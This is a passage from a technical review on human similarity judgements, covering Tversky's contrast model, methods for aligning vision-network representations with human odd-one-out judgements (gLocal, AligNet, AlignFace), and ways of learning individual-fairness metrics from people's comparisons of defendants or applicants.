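Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumed that people focus on the first item in the question, which makes α larger than β.

Suppose people know three features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and six that only China has, and that f counts the features in a set. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −2.2.

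Tversky also tested the model on 12 vehicles. One group listed the vehicles' features and another rated how similar the vehicles were. A measure combining the numbers of common and distinctive features correlated 0.72 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the measure also included how many people had listed each feature.

The wording of the question can change the answer too. In one group, asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. In another, asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanies. No single distance can fit both results. Tversky argued that people give more weight to common features when judging similarity, and to distinctive features when judging difference. Asking for the odd one out may therefore give different results from asking for the most similar pair, although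 researchers usually treat the two as equivalent.

### How much of the objection applies to triplets

Triplet judgements avoid some of these problems. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba and Cuba is similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If these three dissimilarities are 1, 1 and 5, they violate the triangle inequality, because the first two add up to less than the third. But adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which are possible distances and have the same order. As Tversky acknowledges, answers about order alone therefore can't refute the triangle inequality.

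Asymmetry is also less of a problem than it seems. A triplet question compares two items with the same reference, so it never sets the similarity of a to b against that of b to a. If f of a set is the sum of f for each of its features, the contrast model gives the similarity of b to a reference a as

(θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(B) − βf(A).

The last term is the same for every item compared with a, so replacing it with αf(A) makes the formula symmetric without changing any triplet answer. If people follow this version of the contrast model, some symmetric distance can therefore reproduce all their triplet answers. The distance may need extra dimensions to represent how prominent each item is, and fitting those dimensions may take more answers. It would still be wrong when people rate the same pair differently in the two directions.

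Context is harder to deal with. Tversky asked people whether Sweden, Hungary or a third country was most similar to Austria. When the third country was Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When it was Norway, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. The third country appears to have changed which of the other two was more similar to Austria.

Much of this change could come from people splitting their choices between similar options. Someone who thinks Austria is most like a Nordic country can choose only Sweden in the first case, but Sweden or Norway in the second. The two Nordic countries together got 40 per cent, only nine percentage points less than Sweden got as the only Nordic option. In another test, the target was a neutral face. A frowning face got 44 per cent when the other options were two smiling faces, but two frowning faces together got only 20 per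 cent when the third option was a smiling face. Splitting alone can't explain this larger change, but only 50 people saw each set of faces.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both tests with larger groups. People's choices again depended on the third option, but less than in Tversky's tests. Evers and Lakens then had people rank all three options, so that adding a similar option couldn't draw choices away. Across four studies, the average effect fell from 0.23 to 0.09 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero. One of the four studies, which used the faces, still showed an effect of 17.5 percentage points.

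Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, suggest that two opposite effects may partly cancel out. They showed 210 people a target spiral with two options equally close to it in size, one larger and one smaller, and a third option whose size varied. People chose the option on the same side of the target as the third option less often than the one on the other side when the third option was about as close to the target, and more often when the third option was clearly a worse match.

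Splitting explains the first effect but not the second. An experiment with lines gave the same pattern when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. The two main options were equally close to the target, so these experiments show that context can break a tie, but they don't show that it can reverse a clear difference.

### Replies that change the model

One reply to Tversky keeps distances but lets their weights depend on context. According to Born and colleagues, Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can fit people's judgements very well if each context has its own weights. Born and colleagues' model uses a neural network to turn a context picture into a low-rank matrix, and uses that matrix to compare the other pictures. Adding this step improved predictions of the odd one out by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but the step has over nine million parameters,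 and they had about a million training trials.

The improvement is weaker evidence against a fixed distance than it appears. People in the experiment saw a central picture with eight others around it and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers then derived each odd-one-out answer by grouping those two with one unpicked picture and treating the unpicked one as the odd one out. A fixed distance from the central picture to each of the three could also predict this answer. Born and colleagues compared their model only with versions that ignored the central picture, so the improvement may come just from using that picture.

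Another response is to give up distances. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) puts the contrast model into a form that can be trained like any other part of a neural network. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) compares what remains of two documents after removing what they share with a third. The results are asymmetric without separate weights for each direction, because swapping the documents' roles changes what remains. Yearsley and colleagues propose a model in which the other options can help a comparison or interfere with it, because the older models they considered could not explain both effects.

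Tversky wrote that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts. For triplet judgements, the evidence gives little reason not to start with a distance, especially when there are few answers.

### Choosing a form

A researcher can start by comparing the number of parameters with the number of answers. With 2,000 answers and 512 features, they could try weighted features or a matrix of rank 2, which has 1,023 parameters. A matrix of rank 10 is more realistic with tens of thousands of answers, and a full matrix with hundreds of thousands. Frequent errors can raise the number of answers needed several-fold, as they do for maps. These are rules of thumb, because limiting the overall size of the matrix's entries can make a higher-rank matrix usable with fewer answers.

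If accuracy is low on both the training answers and new ones, the distance is too rigid or the features lack something people use. If it is low only on new answers, the distance is too flexible for the number of training answers. Training accuracy well above the agreement ceiling is another sign of too much flexibility. A model that matches 85 per cent of the training answers when the ceiling is 68 per cent has probably learned people's errors. If a simple distance is already close to the ceiling on new answers, a more flexible one can't improve accuracy much.

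To test a distance on new items, researchers have to set aside whole items, along with every triplet that includes them. Tatli and colleagues did this with the 100 food photographs, leaving 20 out of training each time. The Gaussian kernel did best of those they tried. But they drew the test triplets from the whole collection, so only about half would include an unseen dish, and their accuracy figures mix new dishes with familiar ones. Separate figures for triplets with one, two and three unseen items would show how well the distance applies to new items. Tatli and colleagues recommend choosing the kernel by testing on held-out data, since theory can't show which one suits a collection.

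Before using a model with context or asymmetry, a researcher can test whether people's judgements show either. Asking some people to rate pairs in both directions would reveal asymmetry. Having them rank the same two items alongside different third options would reveal context effects without the problem of split choices. If the answers change no more than they do when people answer the same question twice, a fixed, symmetric distance is enough.

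## Correcting vision models with human similarity judgements

A neural network trained on labels or captions turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. These lists imply how similar any two images are, even though nobody trained the network to judge similarity. Researchers can compare these similarities with people's judgements, then adjust the representations so that the two agree better.

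### Comparing a network's choices with people's

A network's odd one out among three images is the image outside the most similar pair, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the inner product of the network's lists for two images divided by the product of the lists' lengths, and it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of people's answers that it matches. On the THINGS judgements, guessing gives 33 per cent and the agreement ceiling is about 67 per cent.

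In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this for a wide range of networks, many of which were trained to recognise the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Better classifiers matched human judgements hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy. Larger networks had no consistent advantage either. The training objective mattered much more than the network's design.

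This is partly because a classifier has to separate the classes but can arrange them in any way. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) that nothing in the training directly encourages a network to put tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) found that the middle layers of their networks agreed with people more than the last layers did. Further training on ImageNet labels raised last-layer accuracy by 6.6 and 10 percentage points in two networks, but lowered it by 7.4 and 6.4 points in two others.

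### A linear correction

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes an early correction. It gives each of the network's features a weight and chooses the weights that best reproduce people's similarity ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 correction is more flexible. It multiplies each representation x by a square matrix W, which can also mix features, and defines the similarity of images i and j as

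S_ij = (Wx_i)ᵀ(Wx_j).

This is the inner-product counterpart of a Mahalanobis distance with M = WᵀW. The probability that people will find i and j the most similar pair among i, j and k is then

e^(S_ij)/(e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).

Suppose the similarities are 2 for the greyhound and the cat, 1 for the greyhound and the canoe, and 0 for the cat and the canoe. The model gives the canoe a 67 per cent chance of being the odd one out, the cat 24 per cent and the greyhound 9 per cent. Training adjusts W to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W.

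For a network with 768 features, W has 589,824 entries, but the judgements cover only 1,854 images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore tested the correction on objects they had left out of training. The best networks reached 60 to 61.5 per cent, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The correction also improved agreement with two other sets of judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, so it wasn't just fitting the odd-one-out format.

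The networks trained on captions had seen between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but all had similar accuracy after the correction. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that more images wouldn't close the remaining gap.

### Keeping fine distinctions

A correction that improves agreement with human judgements can make the representation worse for other purposes. The 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the plain linear correction with one called gLocal, which is also meant to preserve the network's fine distinctions. The table shows results for three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In the five-example task, the program sorts images into classes, given five labelled examples of each. The anomaly score is the chance that the program rates an image from outside a class as more anomalous than one from inside it.

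| Network | Measure | Original | Plain correction | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Odd one out | 52.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| | Five examples | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| | Anomaly score | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L, 400 million images | Odd one out | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| | Five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| | Anomaly score | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L, 2 billion images | Odd one out | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
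| | Five examples | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| | Anomaly score | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The plain correction lowered the larger networks' scores on the five-example task by about 20 percentage points. People's answers about the random sets of three in THINGS mainly reflect broad categories. A correction that moved all birds to nearly the same point would still fit most of those answers, but would leave the network unable to distinguish a robin from a wren. Only 12 per cent of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbour after the plain correction, compared with 76 per cent after gLocal.

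gLocal adds two penalties to the training. One keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the relative distances between images unchanged. The other compares each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others before and after the correction, giving most weight to its closest neighbours, and penalises any change.

The averages in the table include a few small losses. For the CLIP network trained on 2 billion images, accuracy on the five-example task fell from 79.0 to 78.5 per cent on a set of 100 classes, and from 69.5 to 68.4 per cent on textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on tasks with broad categories but hardly changed on the others.

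The gains seem to depend on what people answered. When the researchers trained gLocal on answers that always differed from people's, the correction either left the representation unchanged or made the network substantially worse at other tasks.

### AligNet

A linear correction can only recombine the features a network already has. Changing the whole network takes far more judgements, and collecting them from people would be expensive. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, use a corrected network to generate them. Their method, AligNet, works as follows:

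1. Apply a linear correction to a large network, the teacher, using the THINGS judgements. Instead of single answers, train it on estimated probabilities that people would choose each of the three pairs, so that it also learns where people disagree.
2. Use the teacher's representations to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters.
3. Form sets of three photographs, with two from one cluster and one from another, and calculate the teacher's probabilities for each set.
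4. Train another network, the student, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters.

The teacher matched 61.7 per cent of people's answers on THINGS, where the researchers estimated the ceiling at 66.7 per cent. To test the students, they built a new dataset called Levels from 473 people's odd-one-out answers. Each question uses three images: all from very different categories, all from the same category, or two from one category and one from another.

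| Images in the question | Original networks | After AligNet | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original classifiers improved most on images from very different categories, where they had done little better than guessing. One had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After AligNet, lizards were closer to other animals. On images from the same category, one network had already scored 63 per cent and did not improve.

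Some students scored higher than people did, but this doesn't mean they passed the agreement ceiling. A student's score was how often it matched the majority answer, while a person's score was how often they matched the majority of the other people. If four of five people choose the canoe and one chooses the cat, a student that chooses the canoe scores 100 per cent, while the people average 80 per cent. A student that always gave the majority answer would score 100 per cent on the whole test.

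AligNet also improved performance on other tasks. The researchers tested four networks on ten collections, with one labelled example per class, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. Some of these gains may come from copying a large, capable teacher rather than from the human judgements that corrected it.

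### Using the context picture

Born and colleagues' context-sensitive model, described in the previous section, uses the central picture of a grid question as context, so it can be used to test whether a richer question leads to a better model. They applied it to three networks and to an AligNet version of each. The table shows how often each one predicted the odd one out. The fixed correction learned from the same answers but ignored the central picture.

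| Network | No correction | Fixed correction | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Using the central picture helped every network, including those that AligNet had already brought closer to people's judgements. Researchers with grid answers should therefore keep a record of the central picture. But all the corrections in the table were trained on grid answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether grid questions produce a better model than plain odd-one-out questions that take people the same total time to answer.

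The results for ViT, a network trained on class labels, also suggest a limit to what a linear correction can do. After about a million training examples from this task, the linear correction reached only 46.0 per cent, while the AligNet version reached 57.9 per cent without any training on the task. Retraining the whole network may have recovered distinctions that a linear correction couldn't.

Deriving odd-one-out answers from grid answers also assumes that the two chosen pictures were more like each other than either was like an unchosen one. But someone shown a deer might pick a dog because it is an animal and a forest because deer live there, even though a dog and a forest have little in common. Born and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also had only one person's answer to each screen, so they had to estimate a ceiling by grouping screens that showed the same classes of object.

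### Perceptual metrics and questions about single attributes

Other researchers train networks to measure how similar two images look, for instance to check whether an edited photograph still resembles the original. LPIPS (2018) is a well-known metric of this kind. A later one, DreamSim (2023), combines several networks and learns from people's choices between synthetic images.

*AlignFace* tests whether asking people about individual attributes, such as eye colour or jaw width, leads to a better similarity metric for faces. The researchers took 480 photographs of 120 people and made two edited versions of each, changing between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes. Seventy-eight participants judged which edited face was more similar to the original overall, giving 9,360 answers. Another 611 people gave 73,320 answers about one named attribute at a time.

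The resulting model has two stages. The first predicts how much two faces differ in each attribute. The second converts each difference into a contribution to the overall distance, then adds the contributions. It converts each difference using a learned curve that never falls as the difference grows. The researchers trained the first stage on the attribute answers, then the second on the overall answers. The model can show how much each attribute contributed to a judgement.

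AlignFace agreed with people on 87 per cent of the test questions. Its 12-percentage-point lead over LPIPS was statistically significant, but its leads of 6.6 points over DreamSim and 7.9 over CLIP were not. The test was apparently small, because the reported differences match 53 correct answers out of 61 for AlignFace and 61 out of 76 for DreamSim.

The comparison also favours AlignFace because, unlike the other metrics, it was trained on edited faces of this kind. The researchers removed questions on which 30 to 70 per cent of people chose the same face, so the 87 per cent figure applies only to fairly clear cases.

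None of the experiments trained a comparable model without the attribute answers, so we can't tell whether those answers improved the model's predictions. Based on median completion times, participants spent about 310 hours on the attribute answers, compared with 30 hours on the overall answers. In those 310 hours, they could have given about 96,000 more overall answers, ten times as many as the researchers collected.

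Naming an attribute didn't generally make people agree more either. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the overall question scored 0.60. Six attributes scored higher, one scored the same and thirteen scored lower. Agreement was highest for hair length, at 0.74, and lowest for the distance between the pupils, at 0.46. Some attribute questions may have been hard because neither edit had changed the attribute much.

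The attribute answers help explain what people responded to. Hair length had the most influence when people judged faces from their own ethnic group, but much less when they judged faces from another group. This part of the study covered only White and Asian participants.

### Training on labels and triplets together

Label training and similarity judgements can also be combined from the start. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, did this for a system that helps people classify images by showing them similar examples. Their loss is

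λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (triplet loss),

with λ set to ½. The first part rewards the network for predicting the right label, and the second for placing images as people's triplet judgements suggest.

They tested this on photographs of butterflies and moths and on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Online workers without medical training supplied 4,000 triplet judgements for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. Each set cost about $80. The researchers then showed new participants a test image alongside the nearest example from each class and asked them to choose the image's class. Participants did not see the network's own prediction.

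| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network trained on labels and triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

For the insects, examples from the network trained only on labels were worse than random ones, although the network itself classified 97.5 per cent of the insects correctly. It had learned to separate the classes without learning which images look alike to people. A lookalike from the wrong class shown beside a dissimilar image from the right class could easily mislead someone.

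These improvements in people's decisions are large, but the reason is less clear. When people directly compared the nearest examples from the predicted class, they preferred the combined network's choice only 53 per cent of the time for insects and 52 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray result was not significantly different from chance. The advantage may come mainly from the examples of the other class, which people did not compare in this way. In a simulation for the insects, another network trained on people's triplets chose the combined network's example from the other class 97.5 per cent of the time.

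The combined loss hardly affected how accurately the networks predicted labels. For the insects, it raised accuracy on people's triplets from about 61 per cent to as much as 76 per cent. LPIPS, a general perceptual metric, reached only 55 per cent on the same triplets, where guessing would give 50, so it was a poor substitute for human judgements about these images.

For some versions of the network, Liu and colleagues removed triplets in which the worker had preferred an image from the wrong class, which could have given the network extra information about the labels. In a simulation with artificial insects, they therefore tried triplets in which both alternatives came from the same class, so that the answers contained no information about the labels. These judgements still added something that the labels could not. A simulated person classified 96 per cent of the images correctly using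 the network trained with these triplets, compared with 90 per cent using the network trained only on labels and 72 per cent using triplets computed from the labels.

### Model judgements in place of people's

Collecting the human judgements about THINGS took more than 12,000 people, but once a model can answer similarity questions, each further answer takes very little effort. AligNet's teacher can produce as many as a researcher wants, and Studdiford and colleagues collected about 2.7 million from their 77 language models.

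More capable models don't necessarily give more human-like answers. Studdiford and colleagues compared maps built from the models' answers with a map built from people's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed less with people than some open models that scored much lower on a reasoning benchmark. FastText, a much smaller and older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. Among the 77 models, the best predictor of agreement was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions.

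Models that take images as well as text have similar limits. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels questions. They roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better uncorrected vision networks, but did substantially worse than the AligNet students.

A good average can also hide serious errors. Suppose a model gives the most popular answer to 90 per cent of the THINGS questions, and answers the other 10 per cent with a choice that only one person in ten would make. Since the ceiling is 66.7 per cent, the model would match about 61 per cent of people's answers, nearly the same share as AligNet's teacher.

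Real models' errors do cluster in this way. In the 2022 study, networks handled food and animals well but did worse on sports-related and royal objects. The ImageNet networks made many errors about sports-related objects even when people's answers should have been very consistent. Studdiford and colleagues found that language models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food. The models also agreed with people less about words with several meanings, which may be partly because the models read the word "bat" while people saw a photograph that showed which kind of bat was meant.

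Asking the same model more questions doesn't remove these errors. A careless person's mistakes partly cancel out when researchers average over many people, but a model that places lizards near plants will keep doing so in millions of generated answers. A student model trained on those answers is likely to learn the same mistake. Generated answers also come from a single model of the average person, so researchers can't use them to learn which people disagree or why.

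Researchers can look for such errors by collecting a small set of human answers for each category and comparing them with the model's. The most useful questions are those on which nearly everyone agrees. A model that picks the cat as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra makes an error few people would make, but its choice from a knife, a table and a candelabra reveals very little.

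## Asking people who should be treated alike

Similarity judgements can also be about people, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting bail. Individual fairness, a principle that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a decision-making program to treat similar people similarly. To apply it, someone has to judge how similar any two people are for the purpose of the decision.

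Let D(u, v) be the distance between people u and v, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program is individually fair if its outcomes for any two people differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the program approves one with a probability of 70 per cent, it must approve the other with a probability between 60 and 80 per cent.

Many other definitions of fairness compare averages for groups, such as the approval rates of men and women. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) points out that these definitions give little protection to a person whom the program treats badly. They guarantee only that it also treats someone in another group badly, or someone in the same group well. Individual fairness protects each person, but how well it does so depends on the quality of D.

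Nobody knows how to write D down for most decisions. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of hiring researchers. Specialists in programming languages typically have fewer citations than equally successful specialists in machine learning. A recruiter who knows both fields may recognise two candidates as equally strong, but would struggle to write a formula that covers every possible pair.

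### Sorting everyone by distance from one person

Ilvento's method builds an approximation to D from a person's answers. It uses many triplet judgements and only a few numerical distances, because people aren't used to giving consistent numbers for how alike two people are. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference person, r.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using triplet questions of the form "Is r more similar to x or to y?" To place a new person in the sorted list, compare them with the person in the middle, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.
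3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list.
4. If these distances differ by more than a chosen amount, α, split the list in half and repeat the check on each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the distance of its first person.
5. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

Suppose a college has 16 applicants besides the reference, and α is 0.2. Sorting them by distance from the reference takes at most 49 triplet answers. The first eight are between 0.02 and 0.18 away, the next four between 0.30 and 0.41, and the last four between 0.60 and 0.75.

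The first and last of the 16 applicants are at 0.02 and 0.75, more than 0.2 apart, so the list has to be split. The eighth is at 0.18, within 0.2 of the first, so the first eight all get 0.02. The ninth is at 0.30, too far from the last, so the second half is split again. The twelfth is at 0.41 and the thirteenth at 0.60, so the ninth to twelfth get 0.30 and the last four get 0.60. This takes six numerical answers instead of 16.

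For N people, the method needs on the order of N log N triplet answers and max(1/α, log N) numerical ones. Sorting 1,000 people takes at most 8,977 triplet answers. The bound on numerical answers applies when α stays fixed as N grows. In the worst case in Ilvento's proof, the method needs on the order of (1/α) × log(αN) numerical answers, which is about 66 for 1,000 people and an α of 0.1, up to a constant factor.

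### Why underestimating a distance is safe

The difference between two people's distances from the reference r can't exceed the distance between them. If x is 0.30 from r and y is 0.18, then x and y must be at least 0.12 apart, because otherwise the route from r to x through y would be shorter than the direct one. The method therefore tends to underestimate distances. Underestimating is safe because a program that keeps two people's outcomes within 0.12 of each other also keeps them within any larger distance.

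Rounding can break this guarantee by up to α. The eighth and ninth applicants are at 0.18 and 0.30, but the method rounds 0.18 down to 0.02 and leaves 0.30 unchanged. It therefore estimates that they are 0.28 apart, when the true distance may be only 0.12. Subtracting α from every estimate, and replacing negative results with zero, restores the guarantee and lowers the estimate for these two applicants to 0.08.

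A safe estimate can still be too low to be useful. Two applicants who are both 0.3 from the reference get an estimated distance of 0, although they may be as much as 0.6 apart. The program then has to treat them identically, even if one is much stronger than the reference and the other much weaker. Using several reference people helps because each pair then has several estimates, and the largest is the most accurate, since none of them is too high (apart from rounding).

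Covering a varied population this way may take many references. Suppose we want to cover everyone who has at least 4 per cent of the population within some distance γ. According to Ilvento's formula, 156 references chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of including someone within 3γ of each of these people. Sorting 1,000 people by distance from each reference would take up to about 1.4 million triplet answers. Ilvento regards such guarantees as conservative, and expects that fewer references would often be enough if each were chosen based on the earlier ones.

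The estimated distances can also contradict the triplet answers, putting a closer to c even when people agree that a is more similar to b. This doesn't violate individual fairness, which never requires a program to treat different people differently. But Ilvento notes that individual fairness may not be enough in some settings. For example, it would seem unfair to most people to tax the richest and poorest at the same rate and the middle class at another.

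### What the method assumes about the person answering

Ilvento calls the person who answers the questions a human fairness arbiter, and assumes the arbiter is honest, knows enough about the decision and has no explicit biases. If there are several arbiters, they must agree on every answer. Arbiters must also give numbers that match their triplet answers, detect differences in distance however small, and never change their minds.

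A relaxed version drops the last requirement. The arbiter can answer "too close to call" when two distances differ by less than some amount, α_H, and must do so when they differ by no more than a smaller amount, α_L. Numerical answers can be wrong by up to α_H. People whose distances from the reference are too close to call can share one numerical answer, so the arbiter needs to give only on the order of 1/α_L numerical answers, however many people there are.

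The drawback is a larger error, up to 4α_H. If α_H is 0.1, meaning arbiters can reliably tell two distances apart only when they differ by at least 0.1, an estimate could be too high by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.4 from every estimate so that none is too high would reduce many of them to zero.

Neither version allows for plain mistakes. If 12 per cent of triplet answers were wrong, as they were for one of the green-screen videos, the ten or so answers needed to place someone among 1,000 people would all be right only 28 per cent of the time. Many mistakes would occur in near ties and move a person only slightly, but a mistake in the first comparison would put someone in the wrong half of the list.

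The method also covers only people whom the arbiter has compared. To extend it to others, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from people's features whether someone lies within a given distance of each reference person. The results are all mathematical, so they don't show whether real arbiters or data meet these assumptions.

### A graph of equally deserving people

Lahoti and colleagues use a fairness graph instead of numerical distances. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people who are equally deserving. The graph can come from judging whether pairs of people are alike or different, or from sorting people into classes and joining everyone in the same class.

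When people are hard to compare directly because they belong to very different groups, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and joining people from different groups who have similar ranks. Nobody then has to compare people across groups. With 40 programming-language researchers and 200 machine-learning researchers, the method would join each of the top four in the first group to each of the top 20 in the second, making 80 lines.

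A program then gives each person i a new, shorter list of numbers, z_i, by minimising

(1 − γ) × Σ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^X_ij + γ × Σ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^F_ij,

where the sums run over all pairs. In the first sum, W^X_ij is positive for people whose original features are close and zero for everyone else. In the second, W^F_ij is 1 if a line joins the two people and 0 if not. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the fairness graph counts, and a further condition stops the program from putting everyone at the same point. Each z_i is a fixed combination of the person's features, so the program can calculate it for new people without any new judgements.

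In their experiments on real data, Lahoti and colleagues derived pairs from existing ratings and scores instead of asking people to judge them. They joined neighbourhoods with similar average safety ratings, using a website where residents had rated safety from one to five stars. They warn that residents may view their own neighbourhoods too favourably. For defendants, they used risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They ranked African-American defendants and all others separately by score, then joined people with similar ranks.

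The method predicted reoffending at nearly equal rates for the two groups of defendants. This is partly because the researchers built the graph to treat the riskiest tenth of one group as equivalent to the riskiest tenth of the other, whatever their actual risks. That may be a reasonable standard of fairness, but the researchers chose it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people would judge these defendants to be equally deserving.

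### A distance fitted to "comparable or not" answers

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn a Mahalanobis distance from answers to whether two people are comparable, meaning that they differ only in ways that don't matter for the decision. If x and y are the people's features, and d = (x − y)ᵀM(x − y) is the squared distance, the probability of the answer "comparable" is

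p = 2/(1 + e^d).

This is 100 per cent when d is 0, 54 per cent when d is 1, 24 per cent when d is 2 and 9 per cent when d is 3. Training searches for the matrix M that makes the collected answers most probable. It maximises the average log-likelihood, in which each pair contributes

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

with y = 1 for "comparable" and y = 0 for "not comparable".

Suppose someone judges one pair comparable and another not, and the current squared distances are 1 and 2 respectively. The two answers together have a probability of 0.54 × 0.76, or 41 per cent. Halving every entry in M would make the first answer more probable but the second less so, and the joint probability would fall to 35 per cent, so training would not make that change. The log-likelihood has no local peaks lower than the best one, so small steps can't get stuck at a poor solution.

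If two people have identical features, d is 0 whatever M is, so the formula assigns "not comparable" a probability of zero. But an arbiter might well give that answer after reading something the features leave out. Ilvento mentions a student who took a year away from school, which means something different if the reason was illness rather than suspension.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people mostly agree about what is fair, but they tested the method on answers they constructed themselves. In one test, they treated any two popular baby names as comparable and any positive word as not comparable to any negative word. The learned distance removed five of seven unwanted associations between words, such as links between names common among one ethnic group and unpleasant words.

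In a test on predicting income, a man and a woman counted as comparable only if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. This standard uses past pay to judge who is alike. If an employer had paid a woman $45,000 for work that earned a man $55,000, the two would not count as comparable, although many people would say they should clearly be treated equally.

### Comparisons derived from ratings of defendants

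Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, collected judgements from people, but asked about one defendant at a time. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant rated the same 200 defendants on a five-point scale for how likely they were to commit another crime within two years, and said whether each defendant should get bail.

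The researchers then turned the ratings into similarity judgements. Two defendants with the same rating counted as similar, and a defendant rated 2 counted as closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They chose ratings because organisations often have records of past decisions about individuals, but rarely of comparisons between them. Ratings are also much quicker to collect. The survey took 71 minutes on average, whereas sorting 200 people by distance from one reference could require 1,345 triplet answers, or 3.7 hours at ten seconds each.

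Distances learned from these ratings predicted held-out comparisons significantly better than a plain distance between the defendants' features. In a second test, Wang and colleagues derived the comparisons from the COMPAS tool's scores. The best learned distance reduced the share of wrong comparisons by only two to five percentage points, from between 31 and 40 per cent, though they describe this improvement as large.

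The ratings probably do not measure fairness. A person can predict that two defendants are equally likely to reoffend without judging that a court should treat them alike. The researchers also paid a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended, which encouraged participants to think about prediction.

The same rating could lead to opposite bail decisions, depending on who gave it. On average, participants granted bail to 43 per cent of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend, but one participant granted it to none of them and another to 96 per cent.

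### Direct judgements about pairs of defendants

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people about fairness directly, again using defendants from the COMPAS data. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, answering "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" for each pair. Each defendant's card showed age, sex, charge and criminal history, but not race.

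Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

P is the chance that two annotators picked at random give the same answer about a pair, averaged over all pairs. P_e is the chance they would agree if everyone answered at random, giving each answer as often as the annotators did overall. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

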